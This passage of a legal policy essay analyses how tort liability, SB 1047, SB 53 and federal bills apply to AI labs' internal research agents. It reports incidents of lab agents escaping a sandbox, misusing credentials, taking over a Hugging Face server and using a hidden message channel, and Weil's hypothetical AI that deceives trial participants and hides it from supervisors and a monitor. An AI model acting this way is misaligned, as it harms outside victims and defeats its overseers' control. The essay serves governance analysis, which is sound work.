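| Negligence, if claimants always beat a careless lab | $1.5bn | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Negligence, if claimants beat a careless lab half the time | $0.75bn | $0 | $0.75bn |

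With $500 billion to lose, the lab skips the precaution under strict liability. Under negligence, it takes the precaution if it is sure to lose in court after being careless, but not if it has an even chance of winning. The precaution is worthwhile only if a careless lab has more than a two-in-three chance of having to pay, which requires the victims to sue and win. If there is an 80% chance that they sue and an 80% chance that they then win, the lab has only a 64% chance of paying, so it skips the precaution.

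Delay weakens the incentive further. Suppose claimants are certain to win, but the lab pays them five years after it decides about the isolation. If the lab discounts future money at 10% a year, its $1.5 billion saving is worth about $0.93 billion today, which is less than the precaution costs. Society may discount the future too, though probably less steeply. At 3% a year, avoiding $5 billion of expected harm in five years' time is still worth about $4.3 billion now. If one model passes a flaw to another, it could easily take five years for the flaw to hurt someone and for a court to reach a final judgment. By then, the managers responsible may have sold their shares and left.

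These calculations also assume that a careful lab would survive the catastrophe. After $5 trillion of damage, customers might leave and the government might shut the lab down, even if a jury later found it had taken reasonable care. If the lab would lose its $500 billion either way, winning in court is worth nothing to it, and the precaution again saves it only $0.5 billion. The owners' fear of losing the company is an incentive to be careful, but it would exist without tort law.

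Ramakrishnan relies on Shavell's result to argue that negligence is better than strict liability for catastrophic risks. He adds that under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that good testing gives them some protection from ruin. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. He says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes.

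On his numbers, that incentive is only strong enough to get the developer to adopt the advanced regime. Under the basic regime, the developer spends $10 million and has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. The advanced regime is cheaper, at $50 million, if a court accepts it as reasonable care. But the comprehensive regime costs $200 million even if it removes all liability. Moving to it from the advanced regime would prevent $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million, so a jury applying Judge Hand's test might well require it. The developer would then save money by being careless and keeping the basic regime.

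Economists also disagree about whether negligence generally does better than strict liability when injurers can't pay in full. Shavell assumes that care costs the injurer effort, not money. Richard MacMinn's 2002 paper *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability leads to more care if care costs money, as most of a lab's precautions do. One possible reason is that a firm facing ruin pays for precautions with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims. For the $500 billion lab, this effect is worth only about $2 million, or 0.2% of the $1 billion, so it would not change the decision.

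Even if the lab buys the better isolation, a 0.2% chance of a $5 trillion harm remains, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. Suppose the project would earn the lab $3 billion after the cost of the isolation and would benefit nobody else. The project should not go ahead, but the lab would go ahead under either liability rule, because a careful lab would expect to pay nothing under negligence and only $1 billion under strict liability. Shavell makes the same point with an electricity company that has assets of $100 million and builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

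After the worst outcomes, there might be no court left to award damages. Weil notes in the AXRP interview that human extinction would kill a lab's own staff too, so they have some reason to avoid it. But he thinks the risk to their own lives gives them far less reason to be careful than the loss of eight billion people and all future generations would warrant. Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims of smaller disasters, but it would do nothing about extinction.

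### Models that stay in the lab

The prospect of lawsuits from customers gives a lab little reason to be careful with a model it doesn't plan to sell. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI will reportedly still use Astra's base model (the model after its initial general training) to train later models.

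OpenAI's decision not to release the model protected the public from one set of risks and removed the prospect of claims from customers, but it left open how OpenAI would use the model internally. There is no public evidence that fear of lawsuits affected the decision. Still, if labs must pay when an unreliable model harms customers and seldom have to pay for problems that arise in their own research, any lab can reduce its legal risk by keeping a model to itself while still benefiting from its abilities.

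Later releases restore some of the incentive. If a successor inherits the unreliable behaviour and hurts a customer, the customer can sue, so the lab has a reason to train the behaviour out before selling the successor. The threat of that lawsuit gives the lab much less reason to contain the original model while it works on the successor. A lab could fully fix the product and still let an internal agent roam through other companies' servers during development. It could also decide that its best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, and never release anything based on it.

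### Evidence that only the lab has

People harmed by internal research may have no way to find out what happened. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs reveal so little about their testing and risk management that outsiders often can't check the labs' safety claims. The paper also says that an internal model might establish itself on computers outside the company without any regulator noticing.

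Once a lawsuit begins, the claimant can demand the lab's records. Ramakrishnan counts this as an advantage of negligence liability, because claimants have to investigate a company's internal decisions to show that it was careless. The publicity can hurt the company more than the damages do, and he cites a finding from several studies that the risk to a company's reputation is the more effective deterrent. But a claimant needs to know whom to sue before a court can order anyone to hand over records. Hugging Face had the technical skill to find the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, but a dentist's office whose computers a research agent had used for an afternoon probably would not have that skill.

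The lab also decides how much evidence exists. Suppose its safety staff suspect that an internal agent conceals mistakes and propose a month of tests. If the tests confirm the suspicion and the lab carries on, a future claimant can prove that the lab knew about the danger, and a jury may add punitive damages. If nobody runs the tests, the claimant has to show what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan says this problem is familiar from lawsuits over toxic chemicals, and warns that liability can discourage labs from investigating and disclosing risks.

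Testing also helps a defendant, as OpenAI's reply to the Raine family shows. Whether a lab tests an agent will therefore depend partly on what it expects to find. Tests will probably produce useful evidence for the defence if staff think the agent is safe. But if they have serious doubts, the lab's legal interest may be to avoid testing, even though the tests would be most valuable then.

Ramakrishnan does not think strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence of fault would still expose the lab to punitive damages and probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. Strict liability would also make proof of causation more dangerous to the lab, because the claimant would need little else to win, so a lab might prefer to keep few records of its agents' actions. Under negligence, a jury could treat poor record-keeping as carelessness, which gives the lab some reason to keep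 proper logs.

The problem is especially serious for AI because, as Ramakrishnan points out, society relies on labs to discover many of the risks. He doesn't assume that labs care only about money, but he sees no reason to think they are much more selfless than other companies that make dangerous products. OpenAI's detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. However, OpenAI published it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, so it is weak evidence of what a lab would do if no outsider had noticed.

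### Would a duty to keep records help?

Kierans and colleagues propose much fuller documentation of how labs manage risk, drawing on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. In aviation, the DO-178C standard requires software developers to keep records throughout a program's life so that regulators can trace and audit their work. The proposed records for AI would include decisions to accept a risk and the reasons for them. For instance, if a lab let its agents use a server connected to the internet, it would have to record who approved the arrangement, what could go wrong and why the benefit justified the risk.

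The proposal by Kierans and colleagues includes guidance against the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, which researchers found in the management of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Staff there followed formal procedures while serious safety problems remained. A lab could do the same by filing hundreds of pages of test results but leaving out the one test that worried its engineers. Kierans and colleagues therefore want independent checks as well as documents.

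Even a voluntary standard can have legal force, they argue, because American courts ask what was reasonable, not just what was usual. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not fitting a working radio, although most tugs didn't have one. A claimant could point to the risk management framework published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, and ask why the lab had ignored it. The lab could answer that it had a better method, since a voluntary standard is only evidence of what reasonable care requires.

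Kierans and colleagues think documentation would reduce responsible labs' exposure to liability. They cite research involving judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good governance records can do this for nuclear operators. This is plausible for a lab whose records would show good decisions, but a lab that has made bad ones has an incentive not to keep them. A legal duty would therefore work better than a voluntary standard, because a lab could not choose to remain ignorant. Legislatures could also penalise a failure to investigate.

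In the $500 billion example, good records might raise the claimants' chance of winning from one half to nearly one. Taking the precaution would then save the lab almost $1.5 billion instead of $0.75 billion, so the lab would take it. But records would not make the lab richer or bring the payment forward. They also wouldn't help if the catastrophe would destroy the company whatever a court decided.

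### Gambling when ruin is likely

Liability can make a company more reckless once it has caused a disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that learns it has caused more harm than it can pay for, but will not face judgment for some time. Its owners may "gamble for resurrection" by taking further risks that could earn enough to save the company.

Suppose a lab has $100 billion and expects to owe $150 billion to the victims of a disaster it caused. If it does nothing, its owners will be left with nothing. A rushed research project has a 10% chance of earning $100 billion and a 90% chance of losing $30 billion, so on average it loses $17 billion. If the project succeeds, the lab has $200 billion, pays the victims in full and keeps $50 billion. If it fails, the victims share $70 billion instead of $100 billion, and the owners are no worse off. The project is therefore worth $5 billion on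 average to the owners, who would lose nothing more if it caused a second disaster.

The victims' expected payment falls from $100 billion to $78 billion, before counting any new victims. Creditors and a bankruptcy court might stop the project if they understood what it was, but a research lab can change its experiments faster than a court can act. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence standard reduces the temptation somewhat, because a lab that might still persuade a jury it had been careful the first time has something left to lose, and reckless conduct while the case was pending would make the jury harder to persuade. He adds that a government bailout would not remove the incentive entirely, since executives could still expect to lose money and status if the company failed.

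### What happened in other industries

There is good evidence that liability affects what companies research, but much less that it makes the research itself safer. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers facing different liability costs. Higher costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but the relationship reversed at very high levels. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the view that companies were designing products with lawsuits in mind. It also supports the idea that liability after a sale affects work done before it.

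Vaccines are an example of liability that was probably too high. In 1986, Congress moved most injury claims against American vaccine manufacturers into a compensation scheme that does not require proof of fault. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that vaccine research had flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability. Better science and government purchasing may also have contributed. Even if the shield caused all of the growth, it would still be unclear whether research had been done more carefully before 1986.

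Liability can also stop research in companies that nobody has sued. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines such a case. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in the implants. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. If an AI lab went bankrupt after a disaster, its victims might likewise sue the company that provided its computing power. Cloud companies that feared such suits could refuse to host risky experiments, but they might refuse useful ones too.

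Companies also respond to liability by moving the risk elsewhere. In 1990, when it became clear that Congress would in effect lift the limits on liability for oil spills, Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut back American shipments in vessels they owned or managed. An AI lab could similarly pay a small contractor to run its most dangerous experiments. A contractor with $5 million that caused $5 billion of damage would be even less able to pay than the lab, though victims could still try to show that the lab had been careless in hiring it.

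Mistakes by courts could discourage useful work too. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue on theoretical grounds that unpredictable lawsuits deter companies from innovating. They suggest that regulators set safety standards in advance, and that companies which comply face smaller penalties or, in some situations, no tort liability. Weil, in the AXRP interview, opposes letting regulation displace tort claims against AI labs, because he doubts that a government can yet specify how to make a model safe. A lab could meet every official standard and still know about a danger that the regulator had missed.

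The manufacturing and medical studies suggest that labs will consider future lawsuits when they design a chatbot or decide whether to release it, but they are a poor guide to how labs treat models they never sell. Manufacturers usually faced claims from people who had used their products and could say which product had hurt them, and most of those claims were small enough for the manufacturers to pay. The researchers also measured research spending, new products and patents, which would not show whether a company had properly isolated a dangerous experiment. No study appears to have measured whether the threat of a lawsuit makes an AI lab delay a training run or keep its agents off the internet longer.

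## What do SB 1047 and later laws say about work inside labs?

Legislators can require labs to take precautions instead of relying on the threat of lawsuits. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), only partly fits the way the bill is often remembered, as one about disasters caused by models that labs had already released.

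SB 1047 applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and to expensive modifications of those models.

### SB 1047's duties before training

Many of the bill's safety duties would have begun before a developer started training a model. The developer would have had to protect the model from theft and misuse, even by sophisticated attackers, and be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to write a safety protocol describing its tests and when it would shut a model down, make senior staff responsible for ensuring that colleagues followed the protocol, and publish a copy with trade secrets and other sensitive material removed.

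One clause of SB 1047 directly concerned automated AI research. It would have required a developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use a model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause a critical harm. A lab that planned to have one model prepare training data for the next would have had to consider, before training the older model, whether the newer one could inherit its flaws.

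The developer also had to take reasonable care to keep its models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. This duty resembles the one in negligence law, except that a lab could breach it without injuring anyone.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included mass casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

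These thresholds are some evidence that the bill was meant to address disasters in the outside world. An agent that broke into one company's servers would seldom cause anything close to a critical harm. But the definition included harm from a developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model, and a lab creates, stores and often uses a model before releasing it.

### The exception for training and evaluation

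Stricter duties applied later, before the developer released a model or used it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to compliance with the law. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for such a purpose.

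The exception for training and testing is the best evidence that the bill was mainly about deployed models. A lab that thought a model was too dangerous to release could have kept training and testing it. But the exception did not cover all internal work. If a lab's legal department had used an unreleased model to review contracts, the stricter duties would have applied, as they would on release.

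Automated research, such as a lab using model A to write the training code for model B, is a harder case. The exception covered the training "of the covered model", which most naturally means the model in use, so A's work on B would not have been exempt. The bill's use of "another covered model" for a successor elsewhere supports this reading. The lab could reply that B was also a covered model and that A was only helping to train it. If a court had accepted this argument, the exception would have covered much of the work that labs are now automating. Otherwise, SB 1047 would have banned a lab from using a model in its research whenever that use posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

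The exception would have covered some of the 2026 incidents but not others. The July hacking test was an evaluation, though a judge might have asked whether it was still a "reasonable" one after agents had taken over a server. The OpenAI agent that used a stranger's credential during a training run in May was probably within the exception too. The agents that set up a relay program on Hugging Face's site later that month probably weren't, because they were doing unrelated research. The duties that began before training would have applied to all of these incidents.

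Parts of the bill were clearly written with released models in mind. A developer would have had to keep its safety protocol and test results for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years. If a lab never released a model, that period would never have started, so it is unclear how long the lab would have had to keep these records. The bill also would have required an annual statement of compliance only for models that were in commercial or public use, or available for it.

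### What the attorney general could have done

The bill would have let California's attorney general, but not victims, sue over these duties. If a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed "an imminent risk or threat to public safety", a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A lab that used $1 billion of computing power to train a model could therefore have owed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, even if no one had been hurt.

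The attorney general could also have asked for an injunction, which the bill listed separately and did not tie to either harm or an imminent threat. For a rich lab, an injunction would probably have mattered more than the penalty. In the earlier example, a lab worth $500 billion skipped isolation that cost $1 billion because it would have cut the lab's expected damages by only $0.5 billion. A guaranteed penalty of $100 million would not have changed that decision, but an order to stop the project until the isolation was in place would have.

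Another provision addressed labs moving risky work into companies with few assets. If related companies had arranged their structure to unreasonably avoid liability, a court could have held each of them liable for the whole amount. This would have helped against a subsidiary, but probably not against an independent contractor hired to run a lab's experiments.

Developers would also have had 72 hours to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, for example, a model acting on its own initiative or a serious failure of the developer's controls. If the bill had been in force and had covered the models involved, OpenAI might have had to report two events that preceded the break-in, the agent reaching the internet in late May and the takeover of its package server on 5 July. OpenAI could have argued that neither event demonstrably increased the risk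 of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

SB 1047 would have regulated work inside labs quite closely, though only to prevent very large disasters. It would not have given people injured by a model a new right to sue, but it expressly preserved their existing rights.

In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, not that the bill interfered with research (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). He also complained that the bill ignored whether a developer had deployed its system in a high-risk setting. That complaint makes sense only if the bill also covered systems that had not been deployed.

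### SB 53 and internal use

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 contains more about internal use than SB 1047 did, but it requires much less of labs.

It applies to a developer that has started to train a frontier model, again defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

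The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. As in SB 1047, the harm can come from a model's development, storage or use as well as its deployment. Intangible property counts, so destroying valuable data could contribute to the $1 billion, but a fall in a company's share price could not.

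Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public cannot see them. They may help the state notice a dangerous practice, but the owner of a hacked computer can't use them to find out which lab's agent was responsible.

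SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's central duty, to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks. The legislature's findings mention "due care", but findings impose no obligations. A large developer must write a framework that covers the listed topics, publish it and comply with it. A developer that promises to disconnect its research agents from the internet and then fails to do so has broken the law, but one that never made the promise may not have violated SB 53, no matter how careless it was to leave them connected. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although customers, investors and journalists can read what they publish.

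The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can ask a court to impose it. The state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. A $1 million fine is 0.0002% of the value of a lab worth $500 billion, so the lab's managers would probably worry more about the publicity.

#### Private lawsuits and SB 53

Victims cannot sue for a violation of SB 53, but the law does not limit their other remedies. An injured person could use a lab's breach of its own framework as evidence in a negligence case. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if its violation of a statute injured someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way the statute was meant to prevent. A lab would argue that SB 53 exists to prevent catastrophes, so the presumption shouldn't apply when a model injures one patient. Even if Hugging Face proved that a lab was careless, it would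 still have to overcome the economic-loss rule.

SB 53 gives some employees a right to sue. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general or certain other authorities about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and for her legal fees if she wins. An engineer whose job doesn't involve these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

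### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in, though a spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement.

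The statute recognises four kinds of incident, and three of them require serious harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but nobody appears to have been physically injured, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion.

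The remaining kind requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior." That wording is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion may not apply. It certainly doesn't apply to the agents that misused Hugging Face credentials during a training run and in unrelated research.

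To make the July break-in reportable, the attorney general would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Their hidden message channel is some evidence of deception. Taking over a server through a software flaw is more like breaking a lock, which does not deceive the owner. The conclusion that OpenAI had no duty to report is plausible, but more because there were no injuries and the deception is in doubt than because the agents were taking a test.

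OpenAI could still have violated SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when its staff restarted the tests after the server takeover. There is no public finding that it did. KQED notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed containment failures, and that other companies' silence doesn't prove they had none. Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong, but that the work wasn't finished.

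### Other laws in the states and Europe

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's model, with similar frameworks and reports, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington policy group. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors.

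California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Legislators later amended the bill repeatedly, so readers can't assume the 2025 defence is current law. The table describes the early version to show how a safety law can reduce liability.

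| Law | When duties begin | Internal use | Who enforces it | Must there be harm before a penalty? | Can victims sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York) | 1 January 2027, for companies that train frontier models | Covered by the developer's framework | Attorney general | Not for a missing framework; most reportable incidents involve harm | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Once in force, for companies that train frontier models | Covered by the developer's framework; outside audits | State authorities | Not for a missing framework; most reportable incidents involve harm | The Future of Privacy Forum describes no such right |
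| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | No compulsory duties, since certification was voluntary | Depended on the certifier's standards | Private certifiers, overseen by the attorney general | No fine, but a developer could lose its certificate | Only under existing law, and certified developers had a defence |

A lab with an unreleased model would have gained little from the defence in the early version of SB 813 unless a certifier had approved the model for internal use. With that approval, the defence could have left outsiders worse off, because the lab could have cited its certificate if an agent escaped and damaged someone's equipment.

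Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, covers internal deployment. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's "own use" in the Union. Pistillo sets out several readings under which an internal model would count. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A recital adds that the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab could claim all of these exemptions for its research agents, but an agent that writes training code for next year's commercial chatbot is arguably essential to a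 product, and its purpose is not solely scientific. Even if the Act applies, regulators enforce it with fines, and it gives victims no right to compensation.

### Federal bills that would make labs pay

The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced in October 2026, is the bill most directly relevant to the Hugging Face case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, to anyone who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

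That duty is very close to negligence, and it does not depend on releasing the agent. A lab running a hacking test could hardly deny knowing that its agents might be able to hack. If victims could use the federal act's existing right to sue, a company in Hugging Face's position could recover its response costs by proving that the safeguards were unreasonable, without proving that anyone meant to attack it. The rule for those who run agents is harder to apply, because a court would have to decide what it means for a machine to be reckless. A new statute would probably not apply to the July break-in, since courts presume that new liabilities are not retroactive and the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment.

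The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to stop companies that commit or attempt such hacking offences. A court could therefore restrain a lab's agents before they had harmed anyone. Unlike LASST in its lawsuit against OpenAI, an attorney general would not have to show lost money or property.

Hawley had already sponsored the AI LEAD Act with Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products and create a federal claim for injuries from defective design or inadequate warnings. Private claimants and the federal and state governments could all sue. The act would settle whether software is a product, but it might do little for someone harmed by an internal agent that the lab never distributed.

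*House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 a House Democrat published draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate plan for catastrophic risks. The House draft could help victims of internal research if it covers harm from a developer's own use of a model, but it will leave the existing gap in place if, like products liability, it applies only when a model is distributed.

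### Bills that would protect developers

Other legislators have tried to reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from certain claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make a mistake while using their systems, if the developer has published technical information about the system. The protection would not cover reckless conduct. Since it depends on a professional using the model with a client or patient, it would rarely matter to an outsider hurt by a lab's own research.

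SB 3444, a bill proposed in Illinois in 2026, went further. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for mass deaths and other very large disasters if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it. A lab worth $500 billion that had published its reports would have owed nothing for such a disaster if it was caused by ordinary carelessness, so it would have had even less reason to buy the extra isolation.

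The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House of Representatives published in June 2026, would instead protect auditors. It would require large developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit their handling of catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these auditors would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The developer would remain liable, but victims could not sue a careless auditor even if the developer could not pay.

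### Would a federal override displace tort claims?

The same draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that this override last three years. The override was much narrower than an earlier proposal to suspend state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Even so, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union federation AFL-CIO were among the organisations that immediately questioned the override, while two technology trade associations supported the draft.

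The federal override would mainly affect what developers do before deployment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal rules would govern what the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois now cover. State rules on how people use AI would remain in force, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

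The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws don't separate development neatly from deployment. Automated AI research makes the line even harder to draw, because a lab that sets one model to work on another is using the older model and developing the newer one. A state law requiring labs to log everything their research agents do could count as regulation of either. One useful argument for the states is that the draft itself treats internal use as a kind of deployment. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers' frameworks would have to cover "both internal and external deployment decisions".

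Ordinary tort claims should survive the June draft. Trahan's office lists "common law remedies" among the things the draft would expressly leave alone, and a negligence suit is a common-law remedy. The draft's reference to state laws and regulations also helps claimants. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Her husband sued the engine's manufacturer for not fitting a propeller guard, and the manufacturer relied on a federal statute that barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" with different safety standards. The US Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because it read those words to mean statutes and regulations, not the common law, and because the federal act had a clause preserving common-law liability.

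Such a clause does not protect every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. The statute preserved common-law liability, but the Supreme Court rejected her claim because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. An AI lab might make a similar argument if a federal auditor had approved its methods for isolating agents. It would have to show that the government wanted labs to be free to choose those methods, rather than just set a minimum standard. The June draft looks more like a minimum, since each lab would write its own framework.

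While the override was in force, a state legislature could not make labs strictly liable specifically for training advanced models, because that would be a state law about model development. A state judge could still decide that training is an abnormally dangerous activity, because the judge would be applying the common law. Claimants seeking strict liability would then depend on courts to make a change that courts may prefer to leave to legislators.

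The answer is less clear under the FRONTIER Act, which took over the draft's safety provisions when Obernolte and Trahan split it into separate bills in July. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. These "obligations" could include duties in tort. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a heart catheter that burst during surgery, the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones also barred common-law claims.

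The word "new" should protect an ordinary negligence suit, because the duty to take reasonable care is very old, but it might not protect a suit based on a novel duty. If a state court adopted Ramakrishnan's proposed duty to guard against agents that commit crimes, a lab could argue that the court had imposed a new obligation. That argument would apply only to catastrophic risk, so it should not defeat a suit by the victim of a small break-in. A clause expressly preserving common-law claims, like the one in the June draft, would remove most of the doubt.

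The bill would also give the federal government an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. No other "federal actor" could restrict a model on those grounds. A lab facing a suit for an injunction might argue that "federal actor" includes federal judges. If the court agreed, a neighbour threatened by the model would have to ask a state court for help or persuade the federal government to act.

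None of this had become law by December 2026. In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible vote on a combined package in December. Democrats then won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

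If Congress passed that version, a state could presumably make labs strictly liable for training. But any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. President Donald Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes. MeriTalk reports that he has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation.

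## Could labs be made to pay for near-misses?

A lab that could never pay for a catastrophe may be able to pay for a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. Gabriel Weil wants to use those accidents to charge labs for the catastrophes they risk. The lab would pay while it is solvent and courts still function, because a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm, as Weil notes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*.

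A near-miss is an incident that did little or no harm but could easily have ended in catastrophe. Weil's proposal covers near-misses that injured somebody, because nobody can sue unless someone was injured. The claimant would receive the usual compensation, plus punitive damages based on the catastrophe the lab risked.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part, and it hides this from its human supervisors and from a less capable AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants,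 this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Weil justifies this by arguing that the company was lucky. The system may have had narrow goals, or aimed only to finish this one trial, but the people who chose to use it probably couldn't have known that its failure would be so limited.

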